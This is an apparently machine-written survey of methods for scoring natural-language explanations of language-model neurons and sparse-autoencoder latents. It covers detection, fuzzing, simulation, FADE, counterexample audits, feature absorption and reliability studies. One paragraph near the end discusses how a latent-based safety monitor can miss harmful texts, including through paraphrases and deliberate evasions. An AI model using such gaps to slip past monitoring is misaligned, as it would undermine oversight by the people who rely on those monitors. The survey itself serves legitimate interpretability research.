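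EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 silent passages per latent, so a judge that accepted every passage would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. For the "stop" latent, a judge given the broad explanation accepts all 50 activating passages. If one of the 20 random silent passages contains "stop", the judge wrongly accepts that one too, and the balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. If half the activating passages contain "won't", a judge given the narrow explanation misses the other half, and the balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75.

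Both explanations are wrong, but detection barely penalises the broad one. If all 20 silent passages had contained "stop" in other contexts, the broad explanation would have scored 0.5, which is chance. EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and notes that it gets worse as larger SAEs produce more specific latents.

Fuzzing tests the explanation on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, the unit fires somewhere in every passage, but in 20 of the 70 passages the marks are on the wrong tokens. A judge that accepts 45 of the 50 correct markings (0.9) and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones (0.6) has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, the average of the two rates. In practice, the judges did very badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong tokens were chosen at random.

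Researchers learn more from using detection and fuzzing together. An explanation that gives the right token but not the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. "Passages about refusing to give up" might score well on detection for the "stop" latent, but the judge couldn't tell from it which word should be marked.

If the judge gives a probability for each passage, researchers can also compute the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random activating passage gets a higher probability than a random silent one. Suppose two activating passages get 0.9 and 0.4, and two silent ones get 0.6 and 0.1. The activating passage has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

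Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than simulation because the judge gives one short answer per passage instead of a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing each latent on 100 passages with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
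| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

Estimating a feature's activation on all tokens at once requires the judge's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Simulation may also need a stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave higher simulation scores than the Llama model on average, but the two gave similar detection and fuzzing scores.

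Fuzzing and detection, which need less compute than simulation, also agree with people about as well as simulation does. Raters used a four-point scale to judge how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But raters could not use the scale to mark down an explanation for also fitting passages on which the latent did not activate, so these correlations are little evidence of whether the scores penalize overly broad explanations.

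Paulo and colleagues tried two other ways to separate activating from silent passages. Surprisal measures whether the explanation helps a model predict the words of activating passages more than those of silent ones. Embedding treats the explanation as a search query and checks whether activating passages rank above silent ones. Both correlated much more weakly with the human ratings (0.34 and 0.32), though embedding needs little enough computation for a first pass.

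### Generation tests and FADE

Another way to test an explanation is to have a model write new texts from it and check whether they activate the latent. This catches overly broad explanations that detection misses. For example, if a latent activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a model told only to write about "stop" will also produce texts about bus stops and stop signs, which don't activate it. But the test can miss explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation is "stop after don't", every text may activate the latent, and the test won't show that "won't" works too. When EleutherAI tried this on 300 explanations, a significant fraction produced no text that activated the latent, though the model writing the texts may have been at fault in some of these cases.

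Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine a generation test with three other measures. Their generation score, clarity, compares the unit's activations on newly written texts with its activations on random natural ones:

$$\text{clarity} = |2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1|$$

A score of 0 means that the unit's activations don't distinguish the two groups at all, and 1 means that they separate the groups completely. Because the score is an absolute value, neurons that signal a concept by becoming less active can also score high.

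Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the borderline cases. Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. To compute it, researchers rank the texts by activation and calculate the average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

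where $p_j$ is the share of the top $j$ texts that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept texts that appear among those $j$.

Responsiveness and purity can differ widely. Suppose that 2 of 100 texts express the concept, and they rank fifth and sixth by activation. Each ranks above 94 of the 98 unrelated texts, so the AUC is 0.96 and responsiveness is 0.92. Purity is the average of 1/5 and 2/6, or only 0.27. The unit responds to the concept, but when it fires strongly, the concept is usually absent.

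Puri and colleagues use real units to show what different patterns of scores mean. One unit fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because most new sentences about belts don't activate the unit. Responsiveness and purity are high because the description was close enough to work on natural texts. Another unit's description captures its main concept, but purity is low because the unit also fires strongly on unrelated things.

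The remaining measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the unit is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

A rise from 5% to 24% would give a score of 0.2. The formula doesn't detect units that suppress a concept. The researchers also did not check whether the altered text still made sense.

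Paulo and colleagues have a similar measure, intervention scoring, for latents whose effects are easier to describe than their triggers. One latent makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. In a test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some latents that look meaningless when judged by the other scores may therefore have a clear effect on the output.

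An explainer trained to maximise one score can produce descriptions that do poorly on other measures. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

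### Grading against a rubric

Some researchers skip prediction and ask a language model to grade the unit directly. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScopeSAE* to evaluate an SAE that chooses, for each token, the layer that matters most for the model's prediction. GPT-4o read the examples that activated a latent most strongly, described them in a sentence and scored them from 1 (no pattern) through 3 (a clear pattern with quite a few exceptions) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The new SAE averaged 4.44, compared with 4.15 for a standard SAE trained on one layer.

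This method is simple, but the model grades its description on the same examples it used to write that description, so the method misses the same things as the early human studies that relied on top examples.

The averages also cover only part of each dictionary. Zeng and colleagues removed latents that never reached a fixed activation level or had fewer than four examples, which left 5,319 of 16,384 latents (about 32%) for the new SAE and 2,916 (about 18%) for the standard one. They then sampled 100 from those left. A fixed activation level could also favour an SAE whose latents simply have larger values.

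To check GPT-4o's scores, people graded 100 latents with the same rubric and gave the same score for 91 of them. If nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, as averages above 4 suggest, much of this agreement could be due to chance.

The table below lists which problems each score tends to catch and which it can miss. Only faithfulness and intervention scores test what the unit does to the model's output.

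| Score | What lowers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An explanation that is too narrow or names the wrong tokens | A broad explanation, if the test has few near misses |
| Detection | An explanation that is too narrow or describes the wrong kind of text | A broad explanation, or the wrong token in the right text |
| Fuzzing | An explanation that is too narrow or names the wrong tokens | Missing context |
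| Generation and clarity | An explanation that is too broad or vague | A narrow explanation, or a unit with several meanings |
| Responsiveness | Concept texts that activate the unit no more than others do | Strong activations on a few unrelated texts |
| Purity | Strong activations on texts without the concept | A slightly broad explanation |
| Faithfulness and intervention | A wrong account of the unit's effect on the output | A wrong account of when the unit fires |
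| Rubric | No clear pattern in the top examples | Broad or narrow descriptions, and unrelated weak activations |

### When the explainer is the problem

A low score may mean that the unit has no clear meaning, but it may also mean that the explainer or the judge did a poor job. Puri and colleagues separated these by keeping the SAE and the judge the same and changing only the explainer:

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
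|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Purity more than doubled from the weakest explainer to the strongest, although the SAE had not changed.

A weak judge also lowers scores. In detection, if the judge misses a fifth of the activating passages, even a perfect explanation can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.9. Puri and colleagues compared several judges' ratings of whether texts expressed a concept with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini, a popular cheap judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it. The two models agreed on only 45% of borderline texts, which is a good reason to discard such texts.

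A unit that responds to a more specific pattern can score worse because the pattern is harder to put into words. On Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues found that SAE latents had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Their explanation is that a latent often responds to something quite specific, and the description is close but not precise enough to produce texts that activate it.

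The same problem may help explain a disagreement about dictionary size. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents scored higher. Puri and colleagues found the reverse. When they went from about 16,000 latents to 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and responsiveness and purity fell by less. They suggest that the larger SAE scored lower because it divides concepts more finely, as when Bricken and colleagues' single base64 latent became three. A slightly too broad description would lose little in detection scoring against random passages, but it would score noticeably lower on a generation test. The studies also used different SAEs and prompts, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

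Trying a stronger explainer on the latents that scored badly can help identify the cause. If their scores rise, the original explanations were poor. If they don't, the latents may be unclear, or the test may not suit them, as with the reputation latent. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by a person scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, so by 2024 a better explainer no longer helped much on their scores. Intruder detection avoids the problem because it needs no explanation.

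### Changing the language of explanation

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary English explanations with a small formal language, modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. Users can combine these in sequence, offer alternatives or restrict a pattern to a context. For example, the explanation for a latent that fires on times followed by "p.m." is a field for times and then the symbol "p.m.".

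Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to explain latents from three SAEs, both in a formal language and with two established English-language methods. GPT-4o mini also judged the explanations, using detection, fuzzing and FADE's four measures. They conclude that the formal descriptions are as accurate as the English ones. Their statistical test, which allowed the formal descriptions to score up to 5% lower, supports this for clarity on all three SAEs, but for detection and responsiveness on only one SAE each.

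The new formal language also clearly beat the older English method, which is based on Bills and colleagues' prompt, on clarity for all three SAEs and on several other scores for two of them. Some of this gain could come from a better prompt or from extra examples, since the explainer saw a latent's top 5 examples with the older method, 10 with the formal language and 20 with the newer English method.

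The judge may also have lowered the scores of the formal descriptions. It had only a short definition of the language and a few examples to work from, and it sometimes misinterpreted a description. A good description could therefore have received a lower score because of the judge's error.

The formal descriptions were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the newer English method and 55 for the older one. They were also more consistent. When the explainer saw different examples of the same latent, it produced an identical description 34% of the time in the formal language, compared with 12% and 0% for the English methods. This is partly because the formal language has fewer ways to say the same thing, but that also makes duplicate latents easier to notice.

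To see whether the descriptions helped people, the researchers gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 latents and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each latent and one near miss that wouldn't. They measured how much more strongly the best phrase activated the latent than the near miss did. People did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with the newer English ones on 9 of the 12 latents. The English descriptions often included extra details that misled people. For example, one latent fired on forms of "expected to", but its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about not knowing what "expected to" means, which activated the latent strongly.

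On two latents, the English descriptions worked much better than the formal ones. One latent responded to days of the week in full sentences, but its formal description was just a field for days of the week. Many people who saw that description wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which barely activated the latent. The English description mentioned specific events, so people wrote longer phrases that activated it more strongly. The researchers had chosen latents with accurate descriptions in both languages, so the automated scores did little to predict these differences.

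## Searching for counterexamples to a convincing explanation

Automated scores test an explanation on texts that somebody has already chosen. A harder test is to search for counterexamples, which are texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit, or that activate the unit but don't fit the explanation. These should be easy to find if the explanation only looks clear.

### One neuron, several meanings

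Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about convincing explanations in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a single, simple concept. When the researchers used sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron could seem to represent something else.

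Suppose a neuron responds to both song titles and chemical names. Its top examples will all be song titles in a collection of music reviews and chemical names in a collection of chemistry papers. A rater who sees either set will confidently write a clear label, and reading more texts from the same collection will only make the rater more confident. Bolukbasi and colleagues blamed the illusion partly on each dataset covering a narrow slice of English, and recommended testing a hypothesis on several datasets.

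### Testing OpenAI's best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2. They tested a random sample of 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were among the highest-scoring in the collection.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence to see if the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron did fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the explanation. This gave them two measures:

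$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{cases that fit and fire}}{\text{cases that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{cases that fit and fire}}{\text{cases that fire}}$$

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the cases that fit their explanations, and about half the cases on which they fired did not fit. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

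One objection is that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that a high-scoring explanation covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. Weak, unrelated activations could therefore explain some of the low recall, but not the low precision, because a low threshold makes a neuron more likely to count as firing on "Thursday".

An explanation with these errors could still get a high simulation score, because random test texts rarely contain a near miss and OpenAI used only five random texts per score. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation also includes "2001", and 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five texts contains it is $1-0.99^5$, about 5%.

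The simulation scores also correlated at only −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. A weak correlation is less surprising when every score lies between 0.8 and 1. Still, a researcher could not have used the scores to tell which of these explanations would survive the audit.

The audit's other test was causal. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, Huang and colleagues used prompts of the form "The year after Y is", which the model must complete correctly. They recorded the neuron's activation on a prompt with one year, then inserted it while the model processed a prompt with a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match the first prompt. They found little or no such effect for the neurons they tested.

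This is a demanding test for a single neuron. If many neurons together represent the year, changing one may have no effect even though it contributes. The result counts against the claim that the model stores the year in this particular neuron, which is the claim that matters for editing. Huang and colleagues doubted that neurons were the right units to explain.

### How an SAE can hide an exception

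SAE latents are usually easier to label than neurons, but they have their own kind of failure, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied latents that track the first letter of a word. Such a latent may fire on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" represents that word's first letter instead.

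The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", each of length one and at right angles to the other. Suppose the activation is $s$ on "sun" (ignoring whatever is specific to "sun") and $s+w$ on "short". Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" latent | $s$ | $s$ |
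| Direction of the "short" latent | $w$ | $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Strengths of the two latents on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths of the two latents on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| L1 penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The absorbing dictionary has a lower loss, so training favours it. The encoder can easily learn the exception, because a "starts with S" latent that reads the activation along $s-w$ gets 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Absorption also helps an SAE that keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, because using one latent for "short" instead of two leaves room for another latent.

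Absorption works here because "short" always starts with S, so the specific latent never adds $s$ to a word that doesn't start with S. The same could happen wherever one concept is a special case of another. For instance, a latent for "mentions a weapon" might fail to activate on the most commonly discussed weapons.

The usual checks are bad at finding the exception. Reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries. The general latent fires only on texts that contain a word starting with S, so its top examples all fit the explanation. A detection test would probably miss the exception too, because few of the random passages where the latent doesn't fire will contain "short". But removing this latent to stop the model using first letters would not affect "short".

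### Sensitivity

Researchers can find such gaps by starting from the description instead of the activations and measuring sensitivity, the share of texts fitting the description that make the latent fire. Huang and colleagues called this quantity precision. A latent can have low sensitivity even when the texts that activate it most strongly fit the description very well.

A related measure doesn't use written descriptions. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took texts on which a latent fired, paraphrased them, and measured how often the latent still fired. Their SAEs were trained on GPT-2 activations and kept only the $k$ strongest latents on each input. The team varied $k$ separately from the dictionary size.

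Dictionary size had little effect on sensitivity, but $k$ had a large one. Among rare latents, which the study defines as active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.591 at $k=64$ and 0.497 at $k=128$. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who judged these SAEs by reconstruction would have picked the ones whose rare latents were least sensitive.

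The cause seems to be that when an SAE keeps more latents, more of them score barely above the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them out. In one example, a latent ranked 128th, the last place available, dropped to 155th when the sentence was paraphrased. Across all active latents in the largest GPT-2 SAE, those nearest the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

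The researchers then added a training term that penalises the SAE when a latent active on the original text fails to outrank its competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the term did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

These figures are limited evidence about interpretability for two reasons. A latent that tracks the word "purchase" should not activate when a paraphrase uses "buy" instead, so some of the lost sensitivity may be correct behaviour. The test also averages the activations of all the tokens in a text before passing them to the SAE, whereas researchers normally read latents one token at a time. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* leaves open whether the improved latents are more useful to people.

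### Two labels with perfect scores

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automated the search for counterexamples. Their system takes an explanation of a latent, writes texts that should activate the latent and similar texts that should not, and runs them through the model. It then revises the explanation and repeats this for up to four rounds.

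For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, the system ended up with two very different labels that both got perfect detection and fuzzing scores:

| Measure | "Coding snippets and equations" | "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge's rating | 0.60 | 0.80 |
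| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.064 |
| Cohen's d | 13.07 | 0.99 |

The two perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Detection used only five texts of each kind. In this version of fuzzing, the judge sees texts that activate the latent, with one or two random tokens marked, and decides whether those tokens are responsible for the activation. The correct answer is always yes, so a judge that always answers yes scores 1.00.

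Surprisal and the judge's rating also depend on a language model's assessments. For surprisal, the model rates how well each text fits the label, and the score compares the ratings of the two groups of texts. The judge's rating is a mark out of ten for how well the label describes the latent's top examples. The medical label scored higher on both. The two labels tied on embedding similarity, but that tie is hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, a score of 1.00 would require a far larger gap in similarity than real sentences normally produce.

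Only the last two rows compare how strongly the latent fired. Cohen's d is the difference between the average activations of the two groups of texts, divided by the typical spread within the groups. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance. By these measures, the coding label predicted the latent's activity extremely well, but the weak evidence for the medical label could be due to chance.

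The results for another latent in the same paper cast doubt on what detection measured. One of its labels, about informal French in discussions of technology, scored 1.00 on detection but had a Cohen's d of −0.72, meaning that the texts that should have activated the latent activated it less than the controls did. This would be impossible if, as the paper defines the two groups, the latent fired on the first and not on the second. The most likely explanation is that the system sorted the texts by whether it had written them to fit the label. In that case, detection showed only that a language model could recognise texts written to fit the label, and gave no information about the latent.

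The activation measures are also noisy. A label for the French latent with almost the same wording had a Cohen's d of 2.53, so the particular texts the system wrote must have made a large difference. A single run is not enough to establish what a latent means.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the labels by their average place across all seven measures, which put coding narrowly ahead of medicine (2.29 against 2.57, where lower is better). Averaging places hides the main difference between them, because a gap of 13.07 to 0.99 counts as only three places, and the medical label makes up most of those on the two measures based on a model's judgment. The system flagged the latent as polysemantic. That may be right, but a third label, about compound words in pharmacology and geometry, is better evidence for it than the medical label, with a Cohen's d of 8.54. The latent seems to respond to code,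 equations and some technical vocabulary, and much less to medical research in general.

The overall results are less encouraging than the paper suggests. A revised label ranked first for 79% of latents when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and about 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each original label was compared with up to four revisions, and with four, a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good. The revisions clearly helped in some cases, including the French latent, whose original label didn't mention French, but these win rates don't show that they helped on average.

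### Latents that score well but have several meanings

Zhang and Wang start instead from the purpose of a dictionary of latents, which they say is to provide "atomic interpretable units", the basic parts from which someone can build an explanation of the model's behaviour. Each latent should stand for one concept, and each concept should have one latent. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts, contain no dead latents and use only a few latents on any input. A high average explanation score is imperfect evidence that each latent stands for one concept, and it doesn't address the other requirements.

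To test explanations more strictly, Zhang and Wang give the judge three texts with low, medium and high activation of the latent, and ask it to rank them by activation using only the explanation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

They applied this test to latents from over 600 SAEs. In each SAE, they compared the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation with the rest. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it was slightly reversed for two of the seven SAE designs.

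In some SAEs the gap was much larger, and ordinary scoring missed it. Zhang and Wang picked two SAEs in which the top quarter of latents, the ones that matter most, did worse on the ranking test by 11.8 and 9.5 percentage points. When they scored the same latents with a standard yes-or-no test, the gap disappeared (0.1 and 0.4 points in the other direction).

A latent that fails the ranking test might still track one concept whose strength is hard to put into words, and Zhang and Wang accept that their score is only indirect evidence of how many meanings a latent has. They therefore also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so that no language model had to act as judge. The top quarter of latents were again slightly less specific to a single concept. Among larger models, the top quarter did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three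 Qwen3 models, which is no more than expected by chance.

The framework also exposes feature sharding, Zhang and Wang's term for several latents writing nearly the same direction into the model but firing in different contexts. No test of a single explanation can find this. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 of those firings coincided. Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "His ultimate" usually made "aim" more likely, and by similar amounts. "Fires on 'the'" may accurately describe when the first latent fires, but a person who relied on it would not guess that the two latents do much the same thing.

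### When an imperfect label is good enough

Imperfect labels may still be useful. Huang and colleagues found high error rates but still thought the explanations could help researchers come up with hypotheses. Zhang and Wang cite work arguing that SAEs are good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for, even where they do worse than other methods at detecting concepts chosen in advance.

This is a good reply when the label is only a lead. A researcher who searches a dictionary for latents about medicine loses a few minutes on each misleading label, and later experiments will reveal the mistake. Even the 36% of fitting cases that Huang and colleagues' neurons missed would do little harm, since the researcher needs to find some relevant units but doesn't need any one of them to detect every case.

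Errors in a label matter when somebody relies on it without checking further. If a company monitors a latent labelled "instructions for making explosives" and the latent fires on 64% of such texts, the monitor misses the other 36%. Absorption could make this worse, because the gaps may fall on common, specific cases that have latents of their own. For an edit, the opposite error matters as well, because switching off a latent that also fires on unrelated texts will change the model's behaviour on those texts.

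The purpose of a label determines which errors matter, and researchers have to choose it before the test. A monitor needs high sensitivity on the kind of text it will be used on, including paraphrases and deliberate evasions. An edit needs a latent that is inactive on other text and has the expected effect on the output. If researchers choose the purpose only after seeing where a label fails, they will be able to find some use for almost any label.

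## Repeating and auditing the measurements

Most published scores come from a single run, which doesn't show how much they would vary if measured again. An audit repeats the measurement under slightly different conditions to check whether the score stays the same, whether it distinguishes between latents or dictionaries, and whether it rises and falls with quality where quality is known. A score that passes one of these checks can still fail another.

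### Changing one choice at a time

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by Sinie van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich, audits four automated scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The researchers scored around 250 latents per experiment from an SAE for Pythia-160M, and a similar number from an SAE for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They changed one choice at a time:

- The text came from one of four collections: the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
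- The example texts were ten random picks from the 100 that activated a latent most strongly. The researchers drew five such sets.
- The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording of each explanation was either the original or one of three paraphrases with the same meaning.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure how well the scores repeated, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

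$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. If the within-latent standard deviation is 0.2 instead, the ICC falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

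| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation made little difference to its scores except in fuzzing, where they seem to depend on wording as well as meaning. Changing the example texts changed every score a lot, even though the new texts came from the same collection and activated the same latent strongly.

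In all five draws, the explainer described one latent in Pythia in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanation hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the test texts. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a latent's score is stable by checking whether its explanation stays the same.

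A low ICC can mean that repeated scores vary widely or that the latents hardly differ. Detection's low ICC seems to come from the latents hardly differing. Within a single draw, their detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, and in the paper's examples the scores change in steps of 0.05. Even a little noise can hide differences that small.

### Averages and rankings

Someone who wants to steer a model or trace a circuit usually picks a few high-scoring latents, so the order of the latents matters more than their average. The researchers therefore compared the top $k$ latents from two runs, $A$ and $B$, using the Jaccard overlap:

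$$J_k = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad J_k^{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

where $N$ is the number of latents scored. If two top tens have five latents in common, there are 15 different latents between them, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. With 250 latents, the chance level is 10/490, about 0.02, so this overlap would be about 16 times chance.

For simulation scores on Pythia, the top ten latents from different draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance, so most pairs of draws had none in common. For detection scores, the overlap was 2.1 times chance on Pythia and 1.0 times chance on Apertus. Paraphrasing changed the top ten much less than using a different draw did. On Pythia, the top tens for detection before and after paraphrasing typically shared about nine latents, though ties between scores may have increased the overlap if the program always broke them in the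 same order.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that stable averages can hide unstable rankings. That is true for detection, where the Pythia average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but not for simulation, where the average was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With 239 latents, independent random choices should have moved the average by only a few hundredths, so something must have changed for all the latents at once. The ICC for draws counts such a shared shift as noise, which helps explain why it was slightly negative. However, a shared shift doesn't affect the top-ten overlap, which was also no better than chance.

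### How much depends on the SAE

The researchers also scored two other SAE designs for each model, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. On Pythia, the design accounted for at most 2%. Its share was similarly small on Apertus except in detection scores, where the paper gives 11% in one place and 15% in another. The draw of examples accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores, while the text collection accounted for about half in detection scores.

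These shares depend on how different the options were, and three SAEs trained on the same layer differ less than Wikipedia and source code do. Noise in the scores of single latents also shrinks when researchers average over hundreds of them, so a small share for design doesn't prove that designs can't be compared. The averages are stronger evidence that they can't. The largest gap between designs on Pythia was in simulation, where a standard SAE averaged 0.76 and a Matryoshka SAE 0.60. Five draws from a single SAE covered a range four times as wide as that gap.

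The study tests only whether the scores are reliable, not whether they measure interpretability, and it used one judge and one layer per model. Some of the effect of changing the text collection may also be real. One Pythia latent looked like "descriptions of products, services, or technical processes" on the Pile and like disclosures or directives on Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. A latent that specialises in product descriptions should score lower on an encyclopedia. But the researchers also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, where this explanation is weaker because both collections are broad.

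Van der Ben and colleagues ask future papers to report the text collection, the number of example texts and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Papers should also name the judge. This study used the same judge throughout, but changing the judge can change the scores considerably, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Claude on intruder detection showed.

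### A suite of tests for dictionaries

Repeating a score helps only if the score is worth having. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argued that researchers relied too much on reconstruction and sparsity, and assembled a suite of eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a judge picks the texts that activate a latent |
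| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents reveal a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often specific latents leave gaps in a general one |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leaves its other attributes alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier relying on an irrelevant clue |
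| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class leaves the other classes alone |

In sparse probing, researchers start with texts that people have labelled, for example as French or not French. They find the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups, train a simple classifier on those latents alone, and test it on new texts. If one latent fires on 90% of French texts and 5% of the others, and half the texts are French, a classifier that uses only this latent will be right 92.5% of the time. A high score with $k=1$ means that the SAE learned a single latent for the concept without training on the labels.

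SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier that is supposed to recognise professions can use gender instead. Researchers find the latents most associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

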